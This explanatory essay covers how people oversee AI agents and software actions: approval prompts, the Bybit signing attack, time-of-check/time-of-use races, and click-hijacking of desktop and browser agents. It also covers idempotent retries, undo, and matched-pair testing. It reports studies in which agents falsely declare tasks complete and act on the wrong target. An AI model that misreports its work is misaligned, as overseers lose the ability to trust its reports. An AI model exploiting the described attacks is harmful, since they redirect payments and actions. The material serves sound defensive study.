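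Bybit kept the money in a reserve wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which required at least three authorized people to sign each transaction. The signers reviewed transactions on a web page run by the wallet provider Safe. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered the page's code. The altered page worked normally until Bybit's signers went to approve a transaction from the reserve wallet.

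| | What the page showed | What the signers signed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | a routine transfer within Bybit | a change that gave the attackers control of the wallet |
| Destination | the correct address | a program belonging to the attackers |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, which runs outside code with the wallet's own authority |

The left column is partly a reconstruction. Rivas and colleagues worked out from the altered code that the page would have shown the intended transfer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, likewise said that all the signers saw the correct address, as quoted in Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe's transaction security*. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, which puts the loss at about $1.46 billion, also reports Zhou saying that the page sent the malicious data to a Ledger hardware wallet, a small device with its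 own screen that holds a person's signing key.

The device could therefore have revealed the difference, but probably not in an easily readable form. The signers would have had to compare long strings of characters and notice that a 0 had become a 1. Even the 1 might not have alarmed them, since Bybit had used that type of operation for a genuine transfer in January. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the web page and signed without carefully checking the data.

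More approvers would have added little. Suppose each approver overlooks a wrong target one time in five when the display is accurate, independently of the others. Suppose also that in 1% of wrong-target actions an attacker has falsified the display they all use, so that everyone approves. The chance that n approvers all miss the error is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2ⁿ.

This is about 21% with one approver, 1.8% with three and 1.0% with six. Adding approvers sharply reduces ordinary oversights, but the total never falls below 1%. In an attack like the one on Bybit, the sixth approver is no better able to detect the problem than the first. One approver with an independent source of information would help more than additional approvers without one.

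That approver could be a program, such as the internal service Rivas and colleagues suggest, which checks transactions against fixed policies. A rule allowing only plain transfers to Bybit's own addresses would have blocked this transaction whatever the page displayed, if the wallet could not pay out without the service's approval. They also note that a simpler wallet that could not run arbitrary outside code would have given the attackers fewer options.

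### Reading the transaction on another device

A person can also protect herself by decoding the transaction on a device that the attacker doesn't control. Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) describes the full procedure for a careful signer:

1. Check on the main computer that the transaction data matches the intended action.
2. Check that the transaction's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, is the same on the computer and the hardware wallet.
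3. On a separate computer, check that this hash and the decoded data correspond to the intended action.

If someone has falsified the main computer's display, the hash on the hardware wallet won't match the hash of the transaction the signer thinks she is approving. But checking whether they match takes several minutes per transaction, and Trail of Bits, a security company, thinks few if any people do it routinely. The signer also can't tell from the hash where the money is going.

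Some hardware wallets can display the transaction's individual fields, but this can be almost as bad. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions* shows a device prompting its user to verify the 54th field of a Safe transaction, with more fields still to follow.

Trail of Bits recommends EIP-7730, a standard under which the makers of a blockchain program supply a file specifying how hardware wallets should describe its operations. The device might then show "Swap 0.5 ETH for minimum 800 USDC" instead of a list of numbers. Malware on the computer can't alter that description without also breaking into the device.

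The wallet still needs a description for every program it handles. The attackers would not have supplied an honest one for theirs, so the signers would probably have seen raw data again. That would have warned them only if they had a firm rule to reject anything the device couldn't explain. Someone also has to check that the descriptions are accurate. Trail of Bits says Ledger's security team does this before adding them to the registry. Even when an accurate description shows the wrong recipient, signers can catch the error only if they know the intended recipient from a source other than the compromised page.

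The engineer could use the same idea without cryptography. The database service could send the details of the deletion to her phone, so a disguised or outdated page couldn't change them. Her approval should apply only to the target shown there, in case something changes after she taps "Approve".

### Which actions deserve a prompt

The check-or-act rule weighs the loss that a check prevents against its direct cost and the good work it blocks. A prompt has an additional cost, A, because it weakens attention to other prompts. The rule becomes

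prompt when pdL > c + (1 − p)fG + A.

The testers' results give a rough idea of A. Suppose a session contains one risky action, with a 2% chance of a loss of 10,000. If the person catches 17% of such errors, the prompt prevents an average loss of 34. If 50 routine prompts come first and she catches only 5%, it prevents 10. The routine prompts therefore reduce the average loss prevented by 24, or 0.48 each. If each routine prompt guards against a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 20, it prevents an average loss of at most 0.0034, even at the higher detection rate. The detection rates come from different testers at different points in a session, so this is only an illustration, but the routine prompts would have to be far more useful to be worth showing.

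People seem to look when a prompt marks an obvious decision. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on manipulative web pages. Participants almost always examined the agent's action when explicitly prompted, for instance before it placed an order. But supervision narrowed their attention to the path the agent had chosen, so they became less aware of the manipulation around it.

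A designer should prompt only when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, the software can't settle the question itself, and the prompt can show a fact that might change the person's answer. If the user can easily undo an action, an undo button is better than a prompt. If nobody should approve the action, the software should block it. Under these rules, an engineer could empty a test table without interruption and would see a prompt only when she asked to delete the live one.

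## How to keep the target fixed between looking and acting

An engineer reads a confirmation box that correctly names the test system, and approves the deletion. The command runs five seconds later. If a colleague switches the page to the live database in that time, the command deletes the company's customer records, even though the box was accurate when the engineer read it. Programmers knew this kind of fault, called TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use"), long before AI agents existed, mostly from programs that handle files.

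### A file name that starts to mean another file

MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, describes a program that runs with an administrator's authority but works on files for ordinary users. Before it writes to a file, it checks that the user has permission to write there. An attacker can get past the check like this:

1. She gives the program the name of a file she owns, `notes.txt`.
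2. The program checks her permission for `notes.txt`, and the answer is yes.
3. She replaces `notes.txt` with a symbolic link, an entry that redirects to another file. This one leads to the system's password file.
4. The program opens `notes.txt`, arrives at the password file, and overwrites it with the administrator's authority.

Hardy's compiler became a confused deputy because it used its own authority without checking the user's. This program checks the user's authority but still becomes a confused deputy, because it looks up the name once for the check and again for the write.

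An attacker can exploit even a tiny gap between the two lookups. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) studied a race of this kind in runc, a program that starts containers (isolated environments for running software). runc checked a directory and then looked it up again by name. An attacker who swapped the directory in between could expose the host computer's files inside the container. The median gap was at most 28 millionths of a second, yet the attack succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs. The attacker doesn't need good timing because she can keep swapping the directory back and forth until one swap happens during the gap.

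Such a short gap also makes a repair hard to test, since an attack may fail only because the attacker missed the gap. Naeem and Henry's tool pauses the program just before it uses the name and lets the attacker finish the swap. With the pause, the attack on the faulty version succeeded in all 100 runs.

### Hold the object, join the steps, or attach a condition

The program can avoid the second lookup by opening the file first. The operating system then gives it a file descriptor, a number that refers to the opened file. The program checks and writes through that number, so it writes to the file it checked even if `notes.txt` has been replaced in the meantime.

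This repair has to cover every lookup. Naeem and Henry bypassed earlier fixes in chrony, which keeps computers' clocks accurate, and rpm, which installs software, in places where the repaired versions still looked up a path by name. A descriptor also only keeps the program using the same file, and another program can still change that file's contents.

Another remedy is to make the check and the use a single step. Ubuntu's copy of the Linux manual warns programmers against checking a user's permission before opening a file, and suggests that the program instead switch temporarily to the user's own authority and then open it. The operating system checks permission as part of opening, so even if the name now refers to a different file, the program can open that file only if the user could. An investor does something similar by placing a limit order to buy only at or below a stated price.

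If a program can't combine the check and the action into one step, it can lock the file so that nobody else can change it. MITRE points out that the lock has to come before the check. Locks suit programs that finish in milliseconds, but an agent that locked the customer table while it reasoned for ten seconds would hold up every order that arrived in the meantime.

Web services have a third remedy, which needs no lock. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, describes conditional requests, in which the server tests a stated condition before it carries out the action. The server sends a version tag with each item, and the client returns the tag when it asks for a change:

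`DELETE /tables/customers`
`If-Match: "v88"`

If the table has reached version 89 by then, the server rejects the request with error 412, "Precondition Failed". People usually use this check to stop one person from accidentally overwriting another's changes.

According to http.dev's *if match*, a client that receives error 412 should fetch the item again, reapply its change to the current version, and send the request with the new tag. An agent could easily fetch the new tag and resend the same deletion without checking whether the deletion is still appropriate. The server would accept it, and the condition would have protected nothing. The tag also covers only what the server puts into it. If the test and live databases both number their versions from 1, the live table could happen to be at version 88 too, so the request should also name the server.

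None of these remedies lets the program act first and check for a swap afterward. Naeem and Henry still consider a program vulnerable if it detects the swap only after using the swapped object, because the check can't undo what the program has already done.

### Ten agents on pages that change

An agent that reasons for ten seconds before clicking leaves a gap more than 300,000 times as long as runc's. Jiang and colleagues tested their ten browser agents on 14 cases in which the page changed during that time. They built nine of the pages and took the other five from real websites, including eBay and Google Sheets.

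| What changes | Example | Cases | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | a rotating display moves from advertisement A to B | 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Data | a ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 7 | 10 of 10 |
| Validity | a one-time login code expires | 2 | 10 of 10 |

Three agents that name elements in the DOM passed every layout case, and the other seven failed every one. Naming elements didn't help with changed prices or expired codes, where the button or field stays the same but the reason for acting on it no longer holds.

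Expired codes can also trap an agent in a loop. If a code is valid for less time than the agent needs to read and submit it, the replacement will expire too.

In some of the cases, an agent failed for an error that a user would accept. On Yahoo Finance, for example, it failed if it reported a share price that had changed a few seconds earlier, though a person reading the price aloud might make the same mistake. Jiang and colleagues also scored only whether a mismatch occurred, not how much harm it would do.

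They then tried two defenses on one of the agents, a sample program from OpenAI. They ran each case ten times and counted it as a failure if any run went wrong. Without a defense, all 14 cases failed. Adding a line to the instructions telling the model to be cautious about page updates made no measurable difference, because the model doesn't receive an updated page before the click. The short delays that protect people from last-moment button swaps also do little for an agent, because it isn't watching the screen during the delay.

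The other defense was a check in the software around the model. While the model reasons, two standard browser functions record changes to the page's elements, text and sizes. Just before the click, the software checks this record. If it is empty, the click goes ahead. Otherwise the software cancels the click and alerts the user. With this check, none of the 14 cases failed, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. This measure counts a canceled click as a success, even though the task, such as getting a ticket or logging in, is still unfinished.

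About 0.13 seconds remain between the check and the click. To test whether an attacker could exploit this gap, Jiang and colleagues estimated that the model took 10 to 15 seconds to reason, then scheduled page changes within that range. A change at 13 seconds succeeded in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random moment succeeded in 3 of 1,000. They argue that an attacker can't time the change reliably because the reasoning time varies and can't be observed from the page.

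That argument may be too optimistic, since both strategies relied only on timing. Many automation tools move the mouse pointer to the target before pressing. A page's scripts can react when the pointer arrives, so a hostile page might get a much better signal than it had in these tests.

### Changes outside the page, and changes nobody can see

A monitor inside the browser doesn't detect a window that another program opens on top of the browser. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the time from screenshot to click for Claude Opus 4.6 on an Ubuntu desktop, over ten tasks that included managing files and using a browser. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds.

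Xu then attacked the agent with a program that had only an ordinary user's rights on the same desktop. One second after each screenshot, the program changed something. In one attack, the agent saw a normal checkout form and decided to click "Place Order". A hidden window offering to transfer $9,999 to the attacker then appeared over the button and received the click.

Xu's defense takes a second screenshot just before the click. It compares a small square around the target with the same square in the original screenshot, then compares the rest of the screen, and finally checks for suspicious new windows. All this takes less than a tenth of a second.

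| Change after the screenshot | Clicks redirected without the defense | Changes caught with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Banner in a corner | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Warning dialog | 0 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Window covering the whole screen | 30 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Hidden window raised over the button | 45 of 45 | 45 of 45 |
| Invisible layer inside the web page | 45 of 45 | 1 of 45 |

The defense caught all 180 changes in the first four rows. Half of those trials used a banner or dialog that had not redirected any clicks, so they are better evidence that the defense detects visible changes than that it prevents harm. But it also caught every full-screen and hidden window, which did redirect clicks.

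Comparing pictures failed to catch the attack in the last row. The attacker added a transparent layer that sent the checkout page's order form to another address. The layer did not change how the page looked, and the single detection came from an unrelated animation. Xu suggests also checking the page's structure. Jiang and colleagues' monitor does something similar, but neither paper tests the two checks together.

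Even together, a screenshot and a DOM monitor could miss a colleague switching the engineer's database, because the switch can happen on the server without changing the page.

### The gap between one tool call and the next

Agents that call tools instead of clicking have the same problem. An agent might find a free hour in a calendar and try to book a meeting after someone else has taken the hour. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built TOCTOU-Bench from 66 tasks in banking, chat, travel and office software. They labeled 56 of the tasks as containing a possible race, in which a later call relied on something an earlier call read.

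They tried three defenses:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of plans with a possible race from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring for risky pairs of tools** detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans. The monitor knew what each tool did but not what the user wanted.
- **Fusing two tools into one** reduced the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

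Fusing did far more than the other two, but it leaves the model no chance to interpret the first result before acting. That is fine for "book three o'clock if it is free", because software can test the condition without the model. It doesn't work for "reply to the most urgent email", because the model has to judge which email is most urgent before it can reply.

With all three defenses, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to about five. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the 55 risky plans. A monitor that detects 14% of 55 plans would flag about eight tasks, which is 12% of the 66 tasks, so these figures may count only what the monitor could detect. The shorter gap between looking and acting is the more convincing result.

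Few people have studied this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, lists only two papers on it, this one and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues.

### How exposure adds up

A rough calculation shows how much a shorter gap is worth. Suppose relevant changes, meaning those that would make the pending action wrong, arrive at random at an average rate r. The chance of at least one during a gap of length Δ is

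1 − e^(−rΔ),

and the chance that a change falls into at least one of n such gaps is 1 − e^(−nrΔ). With one relevant change a minute, r is 1/60 per second.

| Gap | One action | 50 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 6.51 seconds, Xu's average without a check | 10% | 99.6% |
| 0.13 seconds, left after the check by Jiang and colleagues | 0.2% | 10% |

The exposed time across fifty checked actions totals 6.5 seconds, about as much as for a single unchecked action. So a long task can still go wrong fairly often, even though each step looks safe.

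The assumed rate of one change a minute would suit a busy page. At one change an hour, an unchecked task of 50 actions has about a 9% chance of encountering a relevant change, compared with about 0.2% for a checked one. The two gaps also come from different agents on different systems.

The assumption that changes arrive at random matters more. Many pages change most in the first few seconds after loading, which is when an agent is likely to take its screenshot. Attackers don't time their changes at random either. Every gap Xu measured was longer than three seconds, so a change one second after the screenshot would have fallen within all of them.

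### Keep, update or reconsider

Canceling a click is safe, but an agent that starts over whenever something moves may never finish. To find a better response, Chen and Wang (2026) separate four moments in *One Step, Four Clocks*: when the interface changes, when the agent can observe the change, when its decision becomes final, and when the application receives the action. An agent can lose a correct answer at different points between these moments.

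| Failure | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | the evidence disappears before the agent observes it | observing while the model reasons |
| Stale | the agent uses an old observation although it has a newer one | revising the decision before it is final |
| Invalidated | the interface changes after the decision is final but before the action arrives | faster delivery |
| Late | the action arrives after the opportunity has closed | a faster response |

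All four can occur with the same total delay, so measuring an agent's speed doesn't show which one happened. Chen and Wang distinguish them by running each task under three conditions. In Paused, the interface waits while the agent thinks, as it does in many tests of agents. In Replay, the agent sees the interface change, but an action that suited the original screen still counts as correct. In Live, the action has to be correct when it arrives.

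One agent based on Qwen3.8-27B had to click a notification. It succeeded in every Paused and Replay trial but failed in every Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds and the notification lasted four. When the agent had to click a drifting balloon, its success again fell from 100% to 0%. This time it met the deadline but clicked where the balloon used to be.

If the screen changes before an agent's decision is final, the agent can keep the planned action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or update only the detail that has changed, such as the click position. Chen and Wang compared these three options over 100 trials in each situation.

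| Situation | Keep | Run the model again | Update the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Named balloon moves among others | 0 | 0 | 99 |

The most surprising result is in the top row, where leaving the click unchanged worked all 100 times because the slow balloon was still under it, but running the model again failed every time. The second model call added as much as 6.1 seconds, and the balloon kept moving during that time. Running the model again works when the screen changes once and then settles. Updating a click or a code took about a thousandth of a second.

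An update can't help when the action itself has become wrong. In a simulated trading task, for example, the signal switches from "buy" to "sell" while the agent is deciding, so the agent has to reconsider what to do. Once the decision is final, no revision can help because the action has already been sent.

The updates in these experiments were also specific to each task. Somebody had to write code to find the balloon or read the new login code, and Chen and Wang name this as the main limitation of their method. Such code would be harder to write for an unfamiliar website.

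An automatic update also needs a rule about which details it may change. If the "Buy" button moves down the page, the click should follow it. If the price rises from $500 to $550 and the user's limit is $600, the agent can go ahead at the new price. At $700 it must reconsider, because code that only replaced the old price with the new one would make a purchase the user had forbidden. For the engineer's deletion, software can safely update the position of the button but not the name of the server.

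Acting faster also helps. Chen and Wang's controller cut response time by 85.5% compared with an existing agent, Agent S3, using the same model, mostly because it called the model less often and asked it for shorter answers. With an eight-second deadline, it succeeded every time and Agent S3 never did. The same improvement would shrink the gap Xu measured from 6.51 seconds to about 0.94. At one relevant change a minute, the chance of a change during the gap would still be 1.6% per action and 54% over 50 actions, so a faster agent still needs a check before it acts.

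### The cost of stopping for harmless changes

Most changes on a web page have nothing to do with the agent's task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that updates such as refreshed advertisements can trigger unnecessary pauses and alerts from their monitor. Xu's defense cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels away from the target have changed noticeably. On a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is a patch of about 64 by 64, so a small chat notification could cancel the click. Xu saw no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but that many trials can't rule out a true rate of nearly 10%, and a user's desktop is usually busier than the test desktop.

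The same formula gives the delay that harmless changes cause. If they arrive at random every ten seconds on average, about half of all 6.51-second gaps will contain one, and the agent will need roughly two attempts per click. If they arrive every three seconds on average, only 11% of attempts will succeed, and each click will take about nine attempts and almost a minute. If a share price updated exactly every three seconds, every gap would contain an update and no click would succeed.

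Alerting the user each time would make things worse, because people stop reading warnings that are nearly always harmless. If the action can wait, the software could instead take a new screenshot and let the model try again.

A narrower check would cancel fewer good clicks. For a ticket purchase, the software could watch the "Buy" button, anything that covers it, and the price, and ignore the advertisement at the side. But someone has to decide which facts matter, and if they leave one out, the agent can act after that fact has changed. A broad check is better for a deletion, where a delay does little harm and a mistake may be permanent, than for a notification that disappears after four seconds.

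### A click with a condition attached

However narrow the check is, the page can still change before the click, because browsers offer no way to check and click in one step. Jiang and colleagues propose two solutions. A browser could briefly freeze the part of the page around the target, so that scripts can't move or cover the button during the click. Or an agent could send its click with a condition, such as the button's identity, position and label. The browser would click only if the condition still held, and would otherwise return an error so that the agent could look again.

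The second idea, like the first still only a proposal, is to make clicks conditional, as the If-Match header does for HTTP requests. The browser would carry out a click only if a stated condition still held. This would close the remaining 0.13-second gap between looking and acting for any condition the browser can test, and unlike a freeze, it wouldn't interrupt the page.

A browser can only test the data it has, though. In the ticket case, the page might still show $500 after the airline's server has raised the price to $700, and a condition on the displayed price would still be met. The server has to test the current price itself, so the agent should send the user's limit with the order.

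The engineer's deletion also needs its condition on the server. In invented syntax, her approval could produce this request:

`delete-table --id 4127 --if-server db-test --if-version 88`

These values have to come from the confirmation box she read. If the page filled them in when it sent the request, it would write `db-live` after her colleague's switch, and the condition would hold. With the values from the box, the live server receives a request meant for `db-test` and rejects it, however long she took to read.

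## How to check the result and test an agent

The engineer's request named the right server and the right version of the table, and her page now shows "Table deleted". That message is weak evidence that anything changed. A browser can ignore a click, a network can lose the request, and a server can reject it. The page may still show its success message in any of these cases if its programmer didn't make it wait for the server's response. Some changes take effect only after the user clicks "Save" or "Apply". *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of how agents handle individual interface controls, therefore checks the committed state rather than whether the agent opened the right menu.

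### What to read back

*LegacyWorld* (2026), a test of agents on older office software, compares snapshots of the system from before and after each run. It checks for the intended change, unrequested changes, and errors in any values the agent reports. The engineer can do the same. Table 4127 should be gone from `db-test`, the other tables there should have the same number of rows as before, and the live system should still have its 48,210 customers.

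She has to query each server by name. If her page had been on the live system, a query through that page would also show that the "customers" table was gone, and she would take this as proof of success.

Agents often don't check the result of an action. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of websites, once normally and once with a fault that a competent user could work around. In one kind of fault, the site returned a success response but changed nothing on the server. Reloading the data would have revealed the problem, but six browser agents failed 70% of these runs. Across all the faults, the agents' pass rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points, compared with 10 points for people on their first attempt. In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent declared the task finished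 although a required change was missing.

An agent's own report is therefore poor evidence too. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents in simulated personal apps. Among agents that announced when they were done, false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures. A second AI model that reads the transcript can also wrongly conclude that the task succeeded, because a long series of plausible actions looks like finished work. *VeriCUA* (2026) tells its judging model not to accept labels such as "saved" or "clicked Submit" as evidence on their own.

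### A payment that times out

Reading back is harder when no answer arrives. Suppose a shop's program sends a payment service a request to charge a customer $50, and the request times out. The program can't determine whether the service never received the request, charged the customer but its reply was lost, or is still processing the charge.

| What happened to the first request | Charges if the program gives up | Charges if it sends a new request | Charges if it repeats the request with the same key |
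|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It succeeded, but the reply was lost | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| It is still in progress and will succeed | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last column uses an idempotency key. An idempotent operation has the same effect whether it runs once or several times, like the command "turn maintenance mode on". Charging a card isn't idempotent, but a key makes repeated requests behave as if it were:

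1. The program creates a unique key, say `order-5531-payment`, and stores it with the order before sending anything.
2. It sends the charge with the key attached.
3. The service records the key and the charge in one database transaction, so that neither can exist without the other.
4. No reply arrives, so the program sends the same request again with the same key.
5. If the service has no record of the key, it charges the card. If it has one, it returns the original result and charges nothing.

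The program no longer needs to know which row of the table it is in. Adyen, a payment company, guarantees in *API idempotency* that a customer pays only once, however often the program resends the call. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes a similar service that saves the first result for each key and returns it every time, even if it was a server error. Retrying with the same key can't clear that error, so the program has to find out what happened before it tries a new key.

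A key also doesn't prevent a request from acting on the wrong target. If the first request specified the wrong customer, the key prevents retries from charging her again, but she is still charged once for somebody else's order.

### When looking is not enough

A careful agent without a key might look up recent charges and resend only if it finds none. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated services for payments, email, support tickets and similar work. When the first request had succeeded and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the request in 0.5% of runs, because they looked first. When the first request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, the same models duplicated it in 56% of runs. The rate was 25% for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Claude Opus 5.5.

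Li proves that an agent cannot solve the second case by checking, however often it checks, unless there is a limit on how long a request can stay in progress. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when the first request fails, which means it must resend within that time. If the first request instead takes effect after eleven minutes, every lookup before then gives the same result as a failure, so the agent resends and the customer pays twice. Waiting works if the service publishes a short limit. When delays in the experiment ranged up to two hours, a program that waited an hour before checking got 84% of the runs right and took an average of 50 minutes.

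Keys worked much better. When Li changed the services so that every write accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 late requests that agents resent with the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the first attempt had no key or the agent made up a new one for the retry.

The strongest models duplicated about 30% of writes on services with an incomplete lookup, compared with 13% on services with no lookup at all. They trusted an empty lookup result, whereas without a lookup they usually asked a human operator, who knew the answer. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so the customer would probably have been the first to notice.

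The choice of key shouldn't depend on the model's judgment. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the correct key and a useless one. Luna retried with the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt described the useless key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models made no mistakes. Software can remove the choice by storing the key and attaching it to every retry.

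The service must also reserve the key when the first request arrives, not when the charge is complete. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a service that fails to do this. A retry arrives while the first request is still in progress, finds no completed charge under the key, and charges the card. The first request then finishes without checking again, so the customer pays twice.

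Services also delete old keys. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) points out that the longest possible delay between two attempts must be shorter than the time the service keeps the key. If the service keeps keys for 24 hours, a program that fails on Friday evening and retries on Monday has no protection. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025) is a draft standard for sending keys, but it leaves the retention period to each service. That version was due to expire in April 2026.

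A shop can prevent a second charge without knowing whether the first one succeeded. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026), agents crashed partway through an action and restarted. The outcome stayed unknown in all 99 trials observed on Windows when the agents had duplicate protection but no step to find out what had happened before the crash. Adding that step resolved all 99.

### Undo, delayed deletion and staged rollout

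If the read-back shows that the engineer deleted the wrong thing, she needs a way to recover it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists three requirements for an exact undo. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person undoing the action must already have the authority to write it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A log entry that contains only "engineer deleted customers" fails the first requirement because it doesn't include the deleted customer data.

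Even an exact undo can erase other people's later work. Suppose an agent edits a document, a colleague adds a paragraph, and the agent then restores its saved copy. This removes the colleague's paragraph along with the agent's edit. Waghmare and Sufi found this kind of loss in both of their test scenarios with later changes. A program that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. If someone else has changed the file since the agent's edit, checking that it matches the saved copy is therefore the wrong way to test an undo.

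Delayed deletion hides the data at once but erases it later. Railway, for example, extended its 48-hour deletion delay to its API. Staged rollout applies a change to a small part of the system first and continues only if nothing goes wrong.

| Method | What it does for the engineer | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Undo | restores the table from a saved copy | the copy is missing or old, or restoring it erases newer work |
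| Delayed deletion | lets her bring back the original table for two days | nobody notices in time, and the live site is down until someone does |
| Staged rollout | deletes 100 customers, checks for complaints or recent orders, then continues | the change can't be divided, or the harm appears only after the last stage |

Delayed deletion suits a database best because it doesn't depend on someone remembering to make a backup. It works poorly for data the company must erase promptly, such as a customer's records after a valid privacy request. Staged rollout is the only one of the three that limits the initial damage, but the engineer still loses the first 100 customers' records unless she combines it with one of the others.

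None of the three reverses an effect that has left the system. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) lists sending an email, posting publicly and issuing a blockchain transaction as examples. A company can replace a leaked password, but it can't take back the customer list that a thief has already used the password to read. A robot can't undo spilling hot water on someone.

An agent can compensate for some of these effects, which *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes from reversing them. A refund compensates for a double charge, but the customer may already have paid an overdraft fee. An undo button should show whether it reverses an effect or only compensates for it. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a dialog that marks which effects it cannot reverse before the user relies on it.

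### Testing with matched pairs

These checks catch single mistakes, but someone deciding whether to give an agent access to the databases needs to know how often it will make them. An agent that deletes without checking which system it is connected to would get a perfect score on an ordinary test, because the page in that test always connects to the test system.

A matched pair is two cases with the same opening screen and the same instruction but different hidden state. The engineer's two databases make such a pair if the instruction is to clear the test data. Both cases must provide a command that prints the server's name, so that the agent doesn't have to guess.

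| | Page connects to the test system | Page connects to the live system |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the table | correct | wrong-target action |
| Agent refuses or asks the user | needless stop | correct |

Each pair has one case where the agent should act and one where it should not, and the agent passes only if it gets both right. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 17 models this way on 263 pairs. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that decides at random can't expect more than 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5%. On average, the models were right in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should not have.

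In many of these pairs, the difference was in the instruction or the available tools, so the agent could spot it before acting. In 97 pairs, it had to discover the problem while working. In 74% of the cases where agents failed to stop in those pairs, they had already received the warning sign. Some agents noticed the problem only after acting. For example, seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

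The final state alone doesn't show whether an agent checked or was lucky. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and Zwer, 2026) examined airline customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a 2025 benchmark. In 8% to 17% of runs with state-changing actions, the agent got the right result but broke the rules for deciding whether to make a change. A test should therefore record whether the agent ran the server-name command before it deleted anything. It should also compare every change recorded during the run with a list of permitted ones, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does to find unauthorized changes in runs that otherwise count as successes.

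Sometimes no check can separate the two cases yet. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) includes 45 matched pairs of cases in which the payment for an online order is still pending. The shop's records look the same in both cases, but one payment will go through and the other will fail. The agent has to wait or ship the goods without knowing which case it is in. A simple program that shipped at the first encouraging sign had the second-highest accuracy of nine programs across the whole test, at 65.7%, because most payments do go through. On the matched pairs, it lost an average of $253.53 per case, the most of any program. The program with the smallest average loss, $103.91, refused to ship until the payment was final.

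### Which agent is better

Suppose agent A acts in 98% of safe cases and 40% of unsafe ones, while agent B acts in 70% of safe cases and 2% of unsafe ones. In a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, A is right 79% of the time and B 84%. In real work, perhaps only 2% of cases are unsafe, which would make A right 97% of the time and B 71%.

Neither comparison takes account of what the mistakes cost. Let a needless stop cost 10 and a wrong-target action cost L. The expected loss per case is

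0.98 × (share of safe cases stopped) × 10 + 0.02 × (share of unsafe cases acted on) × L.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from needless stops | 0.20 | 2.94 |
| Loss from wrong targets, L = 1,000 | 8.00 | 0.40 |
| **Total, L = 1,000** | **8.2** | **3.3** |
| Loss from wrong targets, L = 100 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| **Total, L = 100** | **1.0** | **3.0** |

B is the better choice when the penalty for an error is above about 361, so B is better at 1,000 and A at 100. If a needless stop is just a quick question, with a penalty of 1 instead of 10, the break-even point falls to about 36. If the penalty for a needless stop stays at 10 but only 0.5% of cases are unsafe instead of 2%, A would be slightly better even with an error penalty of 1,000. A company could sensibly use A for test data and B for anything near the live system.

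An agent that makes no errors in the test may still make them later. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in 300 independent unsafe cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So zero errors in 300 cases rules out error rates above roughly 1% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no errors.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 pairs ten times each gives 300 unsafe trials, but an agent that handles a pair well once will probably handle it well every time. Sharma graded 14,445 runs but based the margins of error on 276 independent units, each a single task or a matched pair.

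### ToolSandbox and its successors

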